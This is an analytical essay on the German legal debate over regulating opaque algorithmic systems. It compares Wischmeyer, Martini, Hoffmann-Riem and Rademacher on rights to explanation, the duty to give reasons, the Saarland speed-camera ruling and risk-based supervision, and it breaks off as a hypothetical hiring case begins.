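# Thomas Wischmeyer's place in the German legal debate on regulating algorithms

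## The four scholars and the law they started from

Thomas Wischmeyer is a German professor of public law, which governs the state and its dealings with citizens. Since 2017 he has lectured and written on the legal rules for algorithmic systems, meaning software that sorts, scores or decides, often with methods that learn from data. Many of these systems are opaque, which means that even experts cannot reconstruct why a system produced a particular output, though they may understand its design and can measure its reliability. German lawyers disagree about what the law should require when an authority or a company uses such a system on a person. Many have argued for a right to explanation, which would entitle the affected person to learn why the system decided the case as it did. Wischmeyer rejected that right in 2018 and wanted competent authorities and courts to review machine decisions.

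Mario Martini, Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem and Timo Rademacher, all public lawyers like Wischmeyer, worked on regulating algorithms in the same years as he did. The four were connected through books, a workshop and a government commission.

### Wischmeyer's posts and main texts

Wischmeyer worked as a research assistant at the Federal Constitutional Court and received his doctorate from Freiburg in 2014. After a fellowship at New York University, he came to Bielefeld as an assistant professor in 2017, according to the curriculum vitae in Universität Bielefeld's *Prof. Dr. Thomas Wischmeyer* (2018). He became a full professor there in August 2020, according to a later profile, Universität Bielefeld's *Prof. Dr. Thomas Wischmeyer*. His current staff page, Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Prof. Dr. Thomas Wischmeyer*, lists him in the law faculty, in public law and especially administrative law.

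AI is a small part of his work, at least by volume. His habilitation thesis, the second large monograph that German academics usually write to qualify for a chair, is about information security. Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Schriftenverzeichnis und Vorträge* (2025), a list of his works and talks, includes 54 research articles. Judging by their titles, only about eight deal with AI or automation. The others range from state secrecy to electoral law.

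Wischmeyer established his position in the debate with *Regulierung intelligenter Systeme* ("Regulating intelligent systems"), a 66-page article (Wischmeyer 2018) in *Archiv des öffentlichen Rechts* (AöR), a journal of public law. It surveys the discussion on AI regulation and develops guidelines for future rules, then turns to the opacity of AI systems and the proposed right to explanation. He had presented the material in two talks in November 2017, one on regulating AI and one on the transparency of algorithms. The article was translated into Chinese in 2021 and Japanese in 2022.

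Wischmeyer continued this work in two publications in 2020. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Wischmeyer and Rademacher 2020) collects sixteen chapters in English, mostly by German legal scholars. The first part covers questions common to most AI systems, such as data protection, discrimination and legal personality, and the second covers individual sectors, from social media to taxation. Wischmeyer's own chapter is about transparency. The other publication is a German essay, "Künstliche Intelligenz und neue Begründungsarchitektur" ("Artificial intelligence and a new architecture of reasons"), in which he narrows the problem of the 2018 article to public administration. He asks whether an authority can give proper reasons for a decision if it knows that its system is generally reliable but cannot follow what the system did in that particular case.

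### Hoffmann-Riem, Martini and Rademacher

Hoffmann-Riem is the oldest of the four by a generation. The biographical note in his *Recht im Sog der digitalen Transformation* gives his birth year as 1940 and lists a Hamburg chair from 1974 to 2008, two years as the city's senator of justice and a seat on the Federal Constitutional Court from 1999 to 2008. Since 2011 he has taught at the Bucerius Law School in Hamburg. His article "Verhaltenssteuerung durch Algorithmen" ("Steering behaviour through algorithms") opened the 2017 volume of AöR, a year before Wischmeyer's piece appeared in the same journal. It covers decisions by authorities, but also how algorithms influence what people read, buy and think, often without any formal decision that a person could contest.

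Within months, Martini (2017) picked up several of these points in *Algorithmen als Herausforderung für die Rechtsordnung* ("Algorithms as a challenge for the legal order"), citing Hoffmann-Riem on the subtle steering of users, the weakness of consent as a safeguard and the gaps in EU data protection law. The article condenses interim results of a project funded by the Federal Ministry of Justice. In it, Martini uses the phrase "Blackbox Algorithmus" and credits the metaphor to the American lawyer Frank Pasquale. The same project led to Martini (2019), *Blackbox Algorithmus*, a book of some 400 pages. Its chapter headings show that he classes algorithms as a risk technology and models their regulation on the traditional administration of risks.

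When he wrote these texts, Martini held a chair at the German University of Administrative Sciences in Speyer. He moved to the University of the Bundeswehr Munich in 2024 (University of the Bundeswehr Munich, *Prof. Mario Martini*). He and Wischmeyer both sat on the Data Ethics Commission, the expert body appointed by the German federal government whose 2019 report proposed graded rules for algorithmic systems. *Grundlinien eines Kontrollsystems für algorithmenbasierte Entscheidungsprozesse* (Martini 2019), an opinion he wrote for the federation of German consumer organisations, lists his membership on its title page.

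Rademacher, who was at the University of Hannover in 2020, wrote the chapter on law enforcement in the volume he edited with Wischmeyer. Policing is a hard test for any theory of algorithmic control because the state uses predictions to decide whom to watch or stop. In an essay on responsibility for AI, he asks lawyers to consider that engineers may solve many of the problems. He doubts that the law needs to hold machines themselves responsible, but he expects it to place duties on citizens and companies as suppliers of data. He also wants society to keep some tasks that call on people's own capacity to act responsibly.

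These scholars came closest together on 5 March 2020, at a workshop in Hamburg for Hoffmann-Riem's eightieth birthday. Eifert published the papers in *Digitale Disruption und Recht* (2020). Rademacher spoke on a "new architecture of responsibility" and Wischmeyer on a "new architecture of reasons". Wischmeyer remarks that his title was given to him, and he leaves open whether anything new is needed, so the matching titles are weak evidence of a shared position. Hoffmann-Riem wrote the last chapter of this book and the first chapter of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Martini wrote for neither book, but he is linked to Wischmeyer through the commission and a shared literature.

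### Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied to companies and most public authorities since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The standard example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

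The exceptions are broad. Full automation is allowed if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In cases of contract or consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. For automated decisions under Article 22, Articles 13 to 15 also require that the person receive meaningful information about the logic involved and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing. Whether this amounts to a right to explanation is disputed.

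Martini found the provision narrower than its heading suggests, because the word "solely" leaves out systems that merely support a human decision. He considered a credit score only the preparation of a decision. The Court of Justice of the EU took a wider view in December 2023, holding that the score can itself count as the decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which people do not have to invoke. Martini had described it as a right of defence, while Wischmeyer and Rademacher called it a prohibition in the description of their book. Police and prosecutors, Rademacher's field, fall under a separate EU directive with a similar rule when they investigate or prevent crime.

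### Sections 35a and 39 of the Administrative Procedure Act

German authorities must also follow the Administrative Procedure Act (*Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, VwVfG). Its central concept is the administrative act, an authority's binding decision in an individual case, such as a building permit or an order to close a restaurant.

Section 35a, in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means under two conditions. Another legal provision must permit this for the kind of case in question, and the authority must have neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has discretion when the statute leaves it a choice of what to do once the statute's requirements are met, as when the police may, but need not, break up a gathering. It has a margin of assessment when the courts largely accept its judgment on whether a vague requirement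 is met, typically in grading a state examination. Full automation is therefore limited to decisions in which the statute and the facts dictate the result.

Section 39 is older and far more general. An authority that issues an administrative act in writing or electronically must include the main factual and legal grounds for its decision. If it had discretion, it should also give the considerations that guided it. In his essay in Eifert's volume, Wischmeyer explains that constitutional lawyers attach such weight to this duty because it commits the authority to rational argument, ties officials to the statute that parliament passed, and lets the person concerned judge whether a challenge is worth bringing.

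Under one of the exceptions to this duty, an authority may omit the reasons when it issues administrative acts with the help of automatic equipment and the circumstances of the individual case do not call for a statement. The drafters in the 1970s were thinking of mass notices from mainframe computers, not systems whose operators cannot reconstruct a result, so the exception is a poor guide to how much explanation an AI-based decision needs.

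### Why public lawyers led this part of the debate

In *E-Government*, a report to the association of German public law teachers, Guckelberger traces the first legal studies of automated administration to the late 1950s, when authorities began to use large computers for high-volume work such as taxation. In 1959, Karl Zeidler divided computer-made decisions into a legal and a technical component, and classed the technical one as an "administrative manufacture". Hans Peter Bull objected that the whole decision belonged to the authority because it had programmed the machine.

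Wischmeyer starts his 2020 essay with a distinction from the same period, between making a decision (*Herstellung*) and presenting it (*Darstellung*). The first is how a decision comes about, and the second is how the authority justifies it afterwards. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann used the distinction in a 1966 book on law and automation. So when learning systems arrived, administrative lawyers had sixty years of argument about machine decisions to draw on.

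Public lawyers also worked with stricter law. A company that turns down a customer usually does not have to give reasons, and the customer can go elsewhere. A public authority exercises power over people who cannot choose another state, so it must have a statutory basis, respect fundamental rights, give reasons and answer to a court. An opaque system makes each of these duties harder to fulfil. Private lawyers had their own large topics, above all liability for damage and whether a machine could have some form of legal personality, but the problem of giving reasons fell mainly to public lawyers.

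### Wischmeyer's starting point: AI is already regulated

Wischmeyer starts from the observation that the use of intelligent systems by the state and by companies already involves constitutional, anti-discrimination, data protection and product liability law. Public debate in 2018 often overlooked this and treated AI as an area with no law yet. He therefore thinks lawyers should ask how existing law regulates AI, and then whether that law needs adapting, rather than whether to regulate AI at all. The 2020 volume takes the same approach. It presents AI regulation as a concern for all lawyers rather than a specialised sub-discipline, and counts Article 22 and the 2017 amendments to the Administrative Procedure Act among the first AI laws.

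The claim is correct, and it was useful when the EU's AI Act was still six years away, because it meant that anyone proposing a new right or a new agency had to show what the present rules missed. But it leaves open how well those rules fit, and the ones made specially for automation did not cover most of the AI that German authorities used. Article 22, as Martini read it, and section 35a were both written for full automation. According to Wischmeyer's 2020 essay, the fully automated procedures that German authorities then ran, for instance in taxation and vehicle registration, used conventional rule-based programs as far as he knew. Learning systems were used to prepare decisions or assist officials, as in predictive policing, intelligent video surveillance and the software with which the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees evaluated records of asylum interviews.

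Ulrich Stelkens, in a commentary on the Act, leaned towards the view that AI was not yet an issue for administrative law. Wischmeyer disagreed. People tend to follow a machine's suggestion, so the line between a system that assists and a system that decides is blurred in practice. An official who relies on an output that nobody can explain must still sign a statement of reasons under section 39.

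## Opaque systems: individual explanations or review of the system

What such an official can truthfully write depends on which part of the system is opaque. Wischmeyer worked this out in his 2018 account of the black-box problem, which Rademacher treats as the standard one in *Künstliche Intelligenz und neue Verantwortungsarchitektur*. Wischmeyer took the argument further in his 2020 essay on reasons.

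### The argument against an individual right

Wischmeyer argues that only the individual computation is opaque, not the system's design or its measured performance. Even after an obvious mistake, an authority may therefore be unable to find where the mistake lies.

He argues that human decisions are also hard to explain. Officials have hidden agendas and prejudices, they can lie, and they cannot put much of their own judgment into words. To find out whether a border guard discriminates, one usually has to document many of her cases and look for a pattern, which is also how testers find bias in software. Committee decisions are no easier to explain, because they often depend on how the discussion happened to go.

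Wischmeyer himself limits the comparison between officials and machines. A person can question an official about the case at hand, and people have to assume that they share a logic, because no community could work otherwise. Neither is true of a machine whose processing humans cannot at present understand. Wischmeyer finds this difference convincing in theory but expects people to experience it as one of degree, since questioning an official rarely reveals more than a fraction of the real motives. This conclusion is too quick, because an official who has to answer may also notice an error, or learn a new fact from the person and change the decision.

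Wischmeyer next considers what lawyers mean by reasons. A statement of reasons sets out why, in the authority's view, the facts meet the requirements of the statute. It is not a scientific account of everything that caused the decision. An official who refuses a permit in a bad temper can still give sufficient reasons if the statute supports the refusal. In terms of the older distinction between making and presenting a decision, the duty to give reasons applies to the presentation and leaves much of the making undisclosed.

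Wischmeyer quotes Hoffmann-Riem, whose writings emphasize both how a decision is presented and how it is made. Hoffmann-Riem called the arguments for a decision guarantors of its normative correctness, which emphasizes presentation. But he also gave an essay a title to the effect that the wisdom of a decision lies in its making, and he rejected the cynical view that official reasons hide the true ones. Wischmeyer agrees that making and presentation interact. If a system establishes whether a statutory requirement is met, an authority that does not know how the decision was made is limited in what it can present.

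Wischmeyer concludes that case-level traceability, the ability to reconstruct how an authority reached a particular decision, has always been more a regulative idea than a strict rule. He means an aim the law should approach as far as possible, whereas breaching a strict rule makes an act unlawful. A right to explanation would turn this aim into an enforceable claim. In 2018 he called such a right, as its supporters conceive it, neither feasible nor desirable. It is not feasible if nobody can supply the explanation. Whether it is desirable depends on what people could do with an explanation and what they would lose if authorities had to give up every system that cannot provide one. If thousands of factors contribute to a result, a complete list of them would be accurate but useless to the recipient.

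Wischmeyer still wants the aim pursued, for machines as well as for people. The instruments he lists include labels that disclose the use of an algorithmic system, individual rights to information, access to files, reports to authorities and research into more intelligible systems. He insists that such duties make sense only alongside expert supervisory authorities and suitably trained courts. He accepts the criticism that transparency is an illusion of control only for rules that require nothing beyond transparency. His approach therefore relies mainly on system-level review, which means testing and auditing whether a system is reliable in general, without reconstructing each decision. He admits that, with the technology of 2020, people would learn more about the system's reliability but nothing more about how it decided their own case.

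### Martini's duty to explain

Martini described the same opacity in 2017 but still wanted people to be given reasons. He traced Article 22 to the idea that software must not degrade people to mere objects of its decisions, which is how German constitutional lawyers describe violations of human dignity. To counter opacity, he proposed a duty to give reasons, modelled on section 39 and ideally built into the program. A "digital package leaflet", like the one in a box of medicine, would describe the comparison groups, parameters and principles behind a person's result and the personal data used to produce it.

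Martini acknowledged that the creators of a neural network can often tell only that it has made a decision, not why. He answered that something technically difficult need not be impossible in the normative sense. This is reasonable as a demand on developers, because a legal duty can encourage research, but it gives no guidance to an authority that has to decide today with a system nobody can explain. However, Martini asked for less than the word "reasons" suggests. He required only information on the basic structure of the decision that makes its guiding principles intelligible in the individual case, with more depth where the risk is greater. He saw no need for a general duty to disclose source code.

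In his 2019 opinion, Martini found no clear general duty in the GDPR to give reasons for individual algorithmic decisions. Recital 71, part of the regulation's non-binding preamble, mentions an explanation of the decision "reached after such assessment", but he read this phrase as covering only people who have already put their own view to the company or authority. He therefore wanted legislators to create the duty, both for full automation and for systems that assist a human. Imposing it on companies needed a special justification, because private parties do not normally owe each other reasons. He justified it by pointing to the errors typical of software, which infers from correlations and can fail in ways that surprise people. Trade secrets and third parties' data would limit the duty.

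Martini was much less enthusiastic about another individual right, the right to reasonable inferences proposed by Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt. Suppose a website concludes from a slow mouse pointer that a customer is dissatisfied, when the customer is only tired or has an old computer. Under the proposal, the customer could dispute the inference. Martini objected that nobody has a right to be seen by others in a particular way, and that a supervisory authority is better placed to check whether a model's assumptions are valid. Like Wischmeyer, he wants experts to review the system. They disagree about whether the affected person should also be entitled to an explanation of the individual case, though Wischmeyer concedes that Article 22 and the constitutional right to be heard in court support the view that reasons must explain the individual case.

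Hoffmann-Riem's 2017 article treats opacity as a danger, but any such duty must also take into account a risk of openness, since people who know a system's criteria can adapt their behaviour to evade it. German tax law already guards against this by barring the tax authorities from publishing details of the filters that select returns for closer checking if publication could endanger equal and lawful taxation. The problem is smaller if the information goes to a reviewer bound to secrecy. Martini accepts that solution for trade secrets, which he would withhold from the public but disclose to an authority that keeps them confidential.

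### iBorderCtrl and the reasons for a suspected lie

Wischmeyer tries out his argument on iBorderCtrl, a program that the European Commission helped to fund and that authorities in several member states tested for use on travellers from outside the EU. An avatar questions the traveller and films the answers. An AI component, the Automatic Deception Detection System, then analyses facial expressions and statements for patterns typical of deception. The system was never meant to refuse entry without human supervision. Wischmeyer imagines that a statute allows the authority to turn back people who deceive it, and that the authority relies on the system to establish the deception.

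Such an authority can at least disclose that it used an AI system. It can also name the factors that typically matter, describe the architecture, or even hand over enough data for a full audit. But all of this is information about the system, and nobody can tell the traveller which facial movement or turn of phrase led to this particular result. If a guard writes that the traveller kept looking away, the traveller can answer that the lamp was dazzling, but they cannot answer a score in a comparable way.

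Wischmeyer replies that a guard would also find it hard to state all the reasons for suspecting a lie, and that officials have long relied on devices they cannot explain. He gives the example of the breathalyser, which the police trust because others have tested it. But a laboratory can check a breathalyser against a blood sample, whereas testing a lie detector requires cases where it is known who lied, and these are hard to find at a real border. Wischmeyer himself doubts that any patterns of deception would hold across cultures. iBorderCtrl is therefore an awkward example for him, because system-level review can make up for opacity only if somebody can measure the system's reliability.

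Rademacher sees less difficulty in the formal duty to give reasons. In a footnote, he argues that section 39 requires only the ground that determined the authority's action, which could well be "because computer said so and got it right in 95% of test cases". He sees the harder problem in substantive law, which must settle whether and where to accept decisions from a system that works well in general if no human can follow the individual result. The prevailing reading of section 39 gives him some support because, according to Wischmeyer, it allows an authority to state objectively wrong reasons, provided it actually acted on them.

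Even so, the sentence would tell the traveller very little. If 20 of 1,000 travellers lie, and a system is right about 95% of the liars and 95% of the honest, it flags 19 liars and 49 of the 980 honest travellers. Only 28% of the 68 people flagged lied. These figures are invented, but the problem is general, because the share of correct results in a test is not the probability that a particular accusation is true. To judge that probability, a person or a court would also need to know how common lying is among the travellers and how the errors are distributed. An authority could include this information in its reasons without explaining any of the system's computations. Rademacher's sentence may satisfy section 39 as he reads it, but it does not help people judge whether a challenge is worth bringing, which is what Wischmeyer expects of reasons.

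### The Saarland speed-camera ruling

By then, the constitutional court of the German state of Saarland (Verfassungsgerichtshof des Saarlandes) had dealt with the same conflict over a much simpler machine. Its judgment of 5 July 2019, *Lv 7/17*, decided the complaint of a driver fined €100 for exceeding the limit in a built-up area by 27 km/h. The device, a Traffistar S 350, measures speed with laser pulses. It did not store the raw data, and an expert hired by the driver reported that an independent check of the speed was not even approximately possible.

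The lower courts had upheld the fine because the national metrology institute, the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB), had approved the device. In their view, a court had to look further only if there were concrete signs of a measurement error. The driver replied that he could not find such signs without the data.

The constitutional court heard three experts. Alexander Ratschko of the PTB reported 21,121 test measurements at the institute's reference sites, in all of which the device stayed within the permitted error. He thought that stored data would not help, because only tests at a reference site can show whether a device measures correctly. Johannes Priester and Andreas Schütze disagreed, saying that conditions on the road may differ from anything the testers foresaw, and that conditions differ again when the device is inspected later. They said an expert with the complete raw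 data could check whether a single result was plausible, even without knowing the manufacturer's secret algorithm.

The court ruled for the driver and set aside the decisions against him because they breached his rights to a fair trial and an effective defence. It held that people convicted by the state must be able to learn, question and check the factual basis of their conviction. It extended this principle beyond criminal penalties to all state action, even when the burden on the person is slight. *Rechtsstaat sticht Software* (Verfassungsblog, 2019) describes the principle as almost self-evident for software that the state uses to prove guilt. The ruling binds only courts in Saarland. At federal level, the Bundesverfassungsgericht later dismissed a similar complaint as insufficiently substantiated (*2 BvR 1167/20*, 2023).

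Wischmeyer objects that the Saarland court turned a regulative idea into a rule too early. The court had relied on a Federal Constitutional Court decision requiring that the public be able to check all essential steps of an election, including those done by voting machines. He argues that elections are exceptionally sensitive and a poor guide to administration in general. He prefers a comparison with mass administration, where the legislature may, within limits, let authorities work with general categories instead of investigating every case in full. It may do so less readily in criminal law than in social law. He thinks legislators should decide in a similar way where system-level review is enough. He adds that anyone who wants to ban opaque systems from administration should first ask what the state would give up. Doing without intelligent video surveillance seems bearable to him, but he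 would regard leaving the whole technology to the private sector as a capitulation.

The objection works against the court's broadest language but is much weaker against the actual result. If every state action, however trivial, had to be open to checking in the individual case, authorities could hardly use learning systems at all, and the court only briefly justified going that far. Wischmeyer notes that the gap in this case came from missing data, not from intelligent algorithms, but he sees no essential difference. The difference is essential, though, because even Ratschko thought that storing the data was probably technically possible, so by Wischmeyer's own test the state would have given up very little. His comparison with mass administration also gives the objection little support, because a fine is a penalty and therefore lies near the criminal end of his scale.

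He also puts the choice too starkly when he asks whether reliability tests are enough or whether an authority must account for every detail of a decision. The court asked for something in between, that it be possible in principle to check the result. Priester did not need to know how the device had calculated the speed, since he could calculate it again by other means. The same is possible for some AI systems. If software misreads a number plate, anyone with the photograph can see the mistake, however opaque the network. With iBorderCtrl, the authority could keep the film of the interview, but watching it would not establish whether the traveller had lied. An authority that cannot trace its system's computation should therefore at least have to show that somebody can check the result in another way.

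### Contested law and the problem of legitimacy

So far the machine has only established facts, but Section 39 also requires the legal grounds. Wischmeyer treats these separately because they raise different problems. He thinks legal reasons can come from something without practical reason, because the law requires a defensible argument that follows the recognised methods, regardless of the moral status of whoever supplies it. A machine that assembles arguments from similar cases resembles a poor official who copies passages from earlier decisions without understanding them. This is not ideal, he writes, but it happens, and if the argument is defensible, it counts as a statement of reasons.

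Wischmeyer therefore sees room for machine-written reasons in simple cases. Simple cases are not the same as those that section 35a opens to full automation, since a decision without discretion may require difficult balancing and internal guidelines can make a discretionary decision routine. In hard cases, by contrast, the statute leaves something open, so whoever applies it has to make further choices. Hoffmann-Riem had pointed out in 2017 that making the text of a law machine-readable is not enough, because a system would also have to capture how organisation, procedure and staff influence the way officials apply it. Wischmeyer adds that open wording is a central feature of democratic law, and that legislators should not remove it wholesale to make laws easier for computers to process.

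In 2020, before today's language models, Wischmeyer thought the technology could manage trivial cases at most. His main objection does not depend on that judgment. If an authority lets a system settle a contested legal question, it hands the decision to the system or its designers, and it is unclear what entitles them to make it. More information about the system cannot solve this problem, because the decision would still lack legitimacy. Wischmeyer does not rule out that lawyers could develop a new basis for such delegation, but he leaves the task to others.

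The line between fact and law is harder to draw than his example suggests. He confines the first half of his argument to descriptive requirements, such as whether someone deceived an official, but many statutes use terms that mix description and evaluation. A police officer who may act only if there is a danger must predict whether harm will occur and judge how probable and serious it must be to count as a danger. A system's output of "danger" includes both the prediction and a threshold, and setting that threshold is a legal judgment. If the authority treats the output as a fact and has only its accuracy tested, perhaps no one with a mandate to set the threshold ever did so.

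## Risk-based rules and supervisory bodies

System-level review can replace individual explanations only if somebody carries it out, and no authority can examine every program in the country. Lawmakers therefore have to decide which systems deserve attention, what their operators must do and who checks them. Martini has answered these questions in much more detail than the other three.

### Martini's controls before, during and after use

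In his 2017 article, Martini argues against leaving data protection to users. People value their privacy, but they accept pages of consent forms unread because reading takes time and the service is immediately useful. He therefore wants lawmakers to treat data protection partly as a collective good, which the state secures even when individuals make no effort to protect their own data. He groups the available controls by whether they apply before a company uses a system, during use (including industry self-regulation) or after something has gone wrong.

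Martini's 2019 opinion for the consumer federation turns this timeline into concrete duties. He borrows many of them from older law on dangerous activities, above all from emission control law for industrial plants. Under that law, a government ordinance lists the plants that need a permit, and their operators have duties for as long as the plants run. The comparison suits learning software because a system may behave differently months after it passes a test.

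Martini would require operators of sensitive systems to assess the consequences before using them. The GDPR already requires such an assessment for risky data processing, but he reads it as requiring operators to consider only the protection of personal data. He would add property and physical safety, and he wants operators to publish the results, possibly in a public register. He is much more reluctant about licensing, which he thinks would usually burden companies too heavily. He does consider it for software with which authorities allocate university places, social benefits or subsidies, for applications that could seriously damage health or other fundamental rights, and for those that could affect elections or public opinion.

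During use, the operator would have to be able to prove a statistically valid link between the data and the conclusion drawn from them. The criterion must also be legally permissible. Martini gives the example of a system that learns to recognise excellent employees by the hours they work. The correlation may be real, but the criterion indirectly discriminates against women, who work part-time far more often than men to look after their families.

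Above a certain size and sensitivity, the operator would also have to name a person responsible for managing these risks. Martini compares this person to an insurance company's actuary, who has to find errors, report them internally and press for a remedy. The supervisory authority would get access to the source code, learning mechanisms, data and results. It would also get a technical interface to the version the company is using, since tests on an old copy would prove little.

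Outsiders cannot easily do this work. Martini mentions OpenSCHUFA, a campaign that collected data from volunteers to examine the scores of the credit agency SCHUFA. It soon reached its limits because the data were too few and too uniform. He would still deny consumer associations access to the interface, to protect trade secrets. Instead, he would let them force the authority to run a test if they presented signs of an unlawful practice and showed that they could not otherwise do their job.

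The main difficulty for someone harmed by software is proving their claim. Martini would let them win if they show facts that make it more likely than not that the software used impermissible criteria, unless the operator can rebut this, for example with logs of what the program did. This would give companies a reason to keep good logs even where the law doesn't require them. He would impose liability without fault only in especially sensitive areas such as care robots. He argues that software in general, unlike a car, is not dangerous merely because people use it.

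### Deciding which systems are risky

All these duties cost money, so Martini looks for a threshold below which they do not apply. He finds the simple ones unconvincing. The GDPR exempts many companies with fewer than 250 employees from keeping records of their processing, but the number of employees does not show how sensitive the data are. Turnover is little better, since the Cambridge Analytica scandal showed that a company does not need billions in revenue to threaten people's privacy. French law imposes additional duties on platforms with more than five million visitors a month, but the number of users is also a poor measure of risk. A calculator app with millions of users is harmless, and a robot that transports chemicals may be dangerous even if only 80 of them exist.

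His criterion is how deeply an application can affect fundamental rights, and he proposes to measure this in two steps. A public body first sorts typical applications into classes of high, considerable or low sensitivity, while a separate list exempts harmless ones. The operator can then, if the authority confirms the change, move a system into a lower class by reducing the risk, for instance by anonymising data or training on synthetic data. For the highest class, the law could require an external audit or certification, permanent access for the authority and reasons for individual decisions.

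Martini takes the idea of classes from medicines law, which distinguishes products that any supermarket may sell from those that require a pharmacy or a prescription. He says the comparison is imperfect because medicines law classifies products by their active ingredient, whereas the risk of software depends heavily on where people use it. He therefore needs a longer list of criteria.

Measuring risk is the weak part of Martini's scheme. He defines risk as the probability of harm multiplied by its severity, and he suggests that an authority could give each a value, combine them and compare the result with a statutory threshold. An authority can do this with waste water because it can measure the pollutants. But there is no common unit for losing a job opportunity and losing one's privacy, so multiplying estimates of probability and severity would give a result that looks more exact than it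 is. Martini accepts that the overall assessment involves value judgments, and he calls his own classifications provisional.

It therefore matters who makes these judgments. Martini explains that under the German constitution, parliament must take the essential decisions and may leave the details to a government ordinance. It may not let a commission of technical and ethical experts make binding rules, though the experts may advise. Wischmeyer has the same concern about who decides when the law is contested.

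The Data Ethics Commission also recommended grading rules by risk, and the EU's AI Act later adopted risk classes. Martini had argued that only the EU could impose most of the duties he proposed, because the GDPR largely prevents member states from adding data protection duties of their own. He also feared that companies would move to the country with the weakest rules if Germany acted alone.

### Older law as a quarry or a blueprint

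Martini calls several of his models blueprints, and Rademacher objects to the word. In his essay in Eifert's volume, Rademacher agrees that lawyers know how to deal with risky technologies, with damage whose cause is unclear and with people or animals whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. He therefore recommends using older regimes as a quarry for individual instruments, such as a reversed burden of proof or compulsory insurance.

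Rademacher considers such comparisons dangerous as blueprints for a whole system of responsibility, because each one brings with it a settled idea of who answers for what, and the catchphrase spreads more widely than the qualifications, which usually come later in the article. His main example is a 2018 proposal by the legal scholar Gunther Teubner to treat software agents as responsible actors, by analogy with companies. He says the details of the proposal concern only contracts and damages, but anyone who hears that software should "take responsibility like a company" will expect the same in criminal and public law, which Teubner does not cover.

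The difference matters because machines can take over some parts of responsibility and not others. A fund or an insurance scheme can pay for the damage a system causes, and other programs can test the system and perhaps explain its results. But Rademacher thinks nobody can meaningfully blame software, because punishment expresses disapproval and a program is indifferent to it. If lawyers treat a network of people and machines as one responsible unit, they may find somebody to pay for the damage without finding anyone to blame. He therefore wants them to keep the contributions of individual humans identifiable, as criminal lawyers try to do in negligence cases.

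The philosopher Luciano Floridi holds that people can stop looking for a responsible individual once they accept that the source of an evil is sometimes not human. Rademacher, by contrast, considers blame indispensable, since he thinks people accept technology partly because they can hold someone to account afterwards. His view is plausible for deaths and serious injuries, but less clearly so for a wrongly refused loan, where most people would probably be content with a correction and compensation.

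Rademacher's objection hardly applies to Martini. Rademacher acknowledges in a footnote that Martini critically examines each analogy separately, and the opinion for the consumer federation confirms this. Martini takes continuing duties from emission control law, classes from medicines law and the risk manager from insurance law, but he rejects the general strict liability that applies to cars. He thus takes individual elements from existing law, whatever he calls this approach. His risk manager is even a person whom others can hold to account, although someone who runs a company's risk management is not automatically to blame for every bad result.

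### Self-regulation and unequal power

Hoffmann-Riem's main contribution to this part of the debate is his warning against relying solely, or even mainly, on self-regulation or the market. Rademacher reports in Eifert's volume that Hoffmann-Riem has always insisted that the imbalance of power in the IT sector rules this out. A company that knows far more than its users, and whose users have nowhere else to go, has little reason to write strict rules for itself. The warning still allows for private standards alongside public law.

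It also follows from Hoffmann-Riem's wider approach to governance. He uses the term "architecture" to draw attention to the infrastructures in which algorithms operate and the other conditions that shape their effects. From this perspective, a rule for a single algorithm can miss the source of the problem. For example, a fair ranking formula does little for a small supplier if one platform controls access to all the customers.

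Martini gives industry a larger role but shares some of the scepticism. Earlier codes of conduct were often vague, had no sanctions and largely repeated existing law. He also cites research suggesting that such codes hardly influence programmers' ethical decisions. He proposes an "Algorithmic Responsibility Codex" based on the German code for listed companies. A commission with members from consumer groups, business, government and academia would write recommendations. Every provider of sensitive software would have to declare each year whether it follows them and, if not, why. The authority could fine providers for false declarations.

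Providers can be fined only for lying. A provider that openly rejects a recommendation and gives a reason has complied, and any further pressure has to come from customers who care enough to leave. Hoffmann-Riem's objection therefore applies to this proposal wherever customers cannot leave. Martini partly answers this objection, because he wants the code in addition to binding duties and state supervision.

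### A new agency or stronger existing ones

When Martini wrote his opinion, supervision of algorithms in Germany was divided among the Federal Cartel Office, the financial regulator BaFin, the media authorities of the states, the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency and the data protection authorities. He acknowledges that a single algorithm authority could build up technical expertise quickly, but he rejects the idea for three reasons. Such an authority would still need specialists in competition, discrimination and data protection law. The constitution leaves the enforcement of most federal statutes to the states. And EU law guarantees independent data protection authorities, so Germany could not simply transfer their powers.

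Instead, he proposes a federal support unit that would develop testing methods, train teams and send them to whichever authority needs them. He compares it to the Federal Office for Information Security and to the PTB, the metrology institute from the Saarland case. One risk is that judges could defer to a respected software testing unit, as the lower courts in Saarland had deferred to the PTB.

Rademacher observed in 2020 that nobody was yet building the central agency that many had called for. Legislators were choosing solutions for individual sectors, such as the extensive rights to information about online platforms that a new treaty between the German states was to give the media authorities. He cares less about the institution's form than about when it starts studying a technology. An authority that starts only after the first scandal depends on what the companies tell it. He cites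 a Federal Constitutional Court decision on emission control, under which the legislature may leave gaps in knowledge to the experts for a while but must eventually ensure that somebody, such as an expert body, sets standards.

Wischmeyer treats risk-based regulation as the common model of the debate and notes that it leaves open whether rules should apply to single sectors or to all of them, how to grade the risks and how much to leave to self-regulation. His position on supervisory bodies is harder to determine. He calls for expert authorities and trained courts, but this could mean either a new agency or better-equipped existing ones. Two remarks that Rademacher takes up in Eifert's volume point towards existing institutions, without excluding a new agency. In 2018, Wischmeyer saw no need for entirely new structures of responsibility and considered the exact distribution of the burdens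 the real difficulty. He later discussed public procurement, which Rademacher mentions as a way for the state to acquire knowledge about the systems it buys.

Wischmeyer insists on the role of the courts, which Martini's institutional plan largely leaves out. Martini eases the burden of proof, but a judge still has to decide whether a statistical test shows a fault in the system or a chance result. Martini also warns that a single test result may be illusory. A support unit that serves only the authorities would not help the judge interpret the test.

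### An illustration: software that screens job applicants

A hypothetical case makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a large employer receives 2,000 applications, half of them from women, and its software recommends 100 men and 60 women for interviews. Only Martini classified this type of software himself, so the positions of the other three are inferences from their general views.

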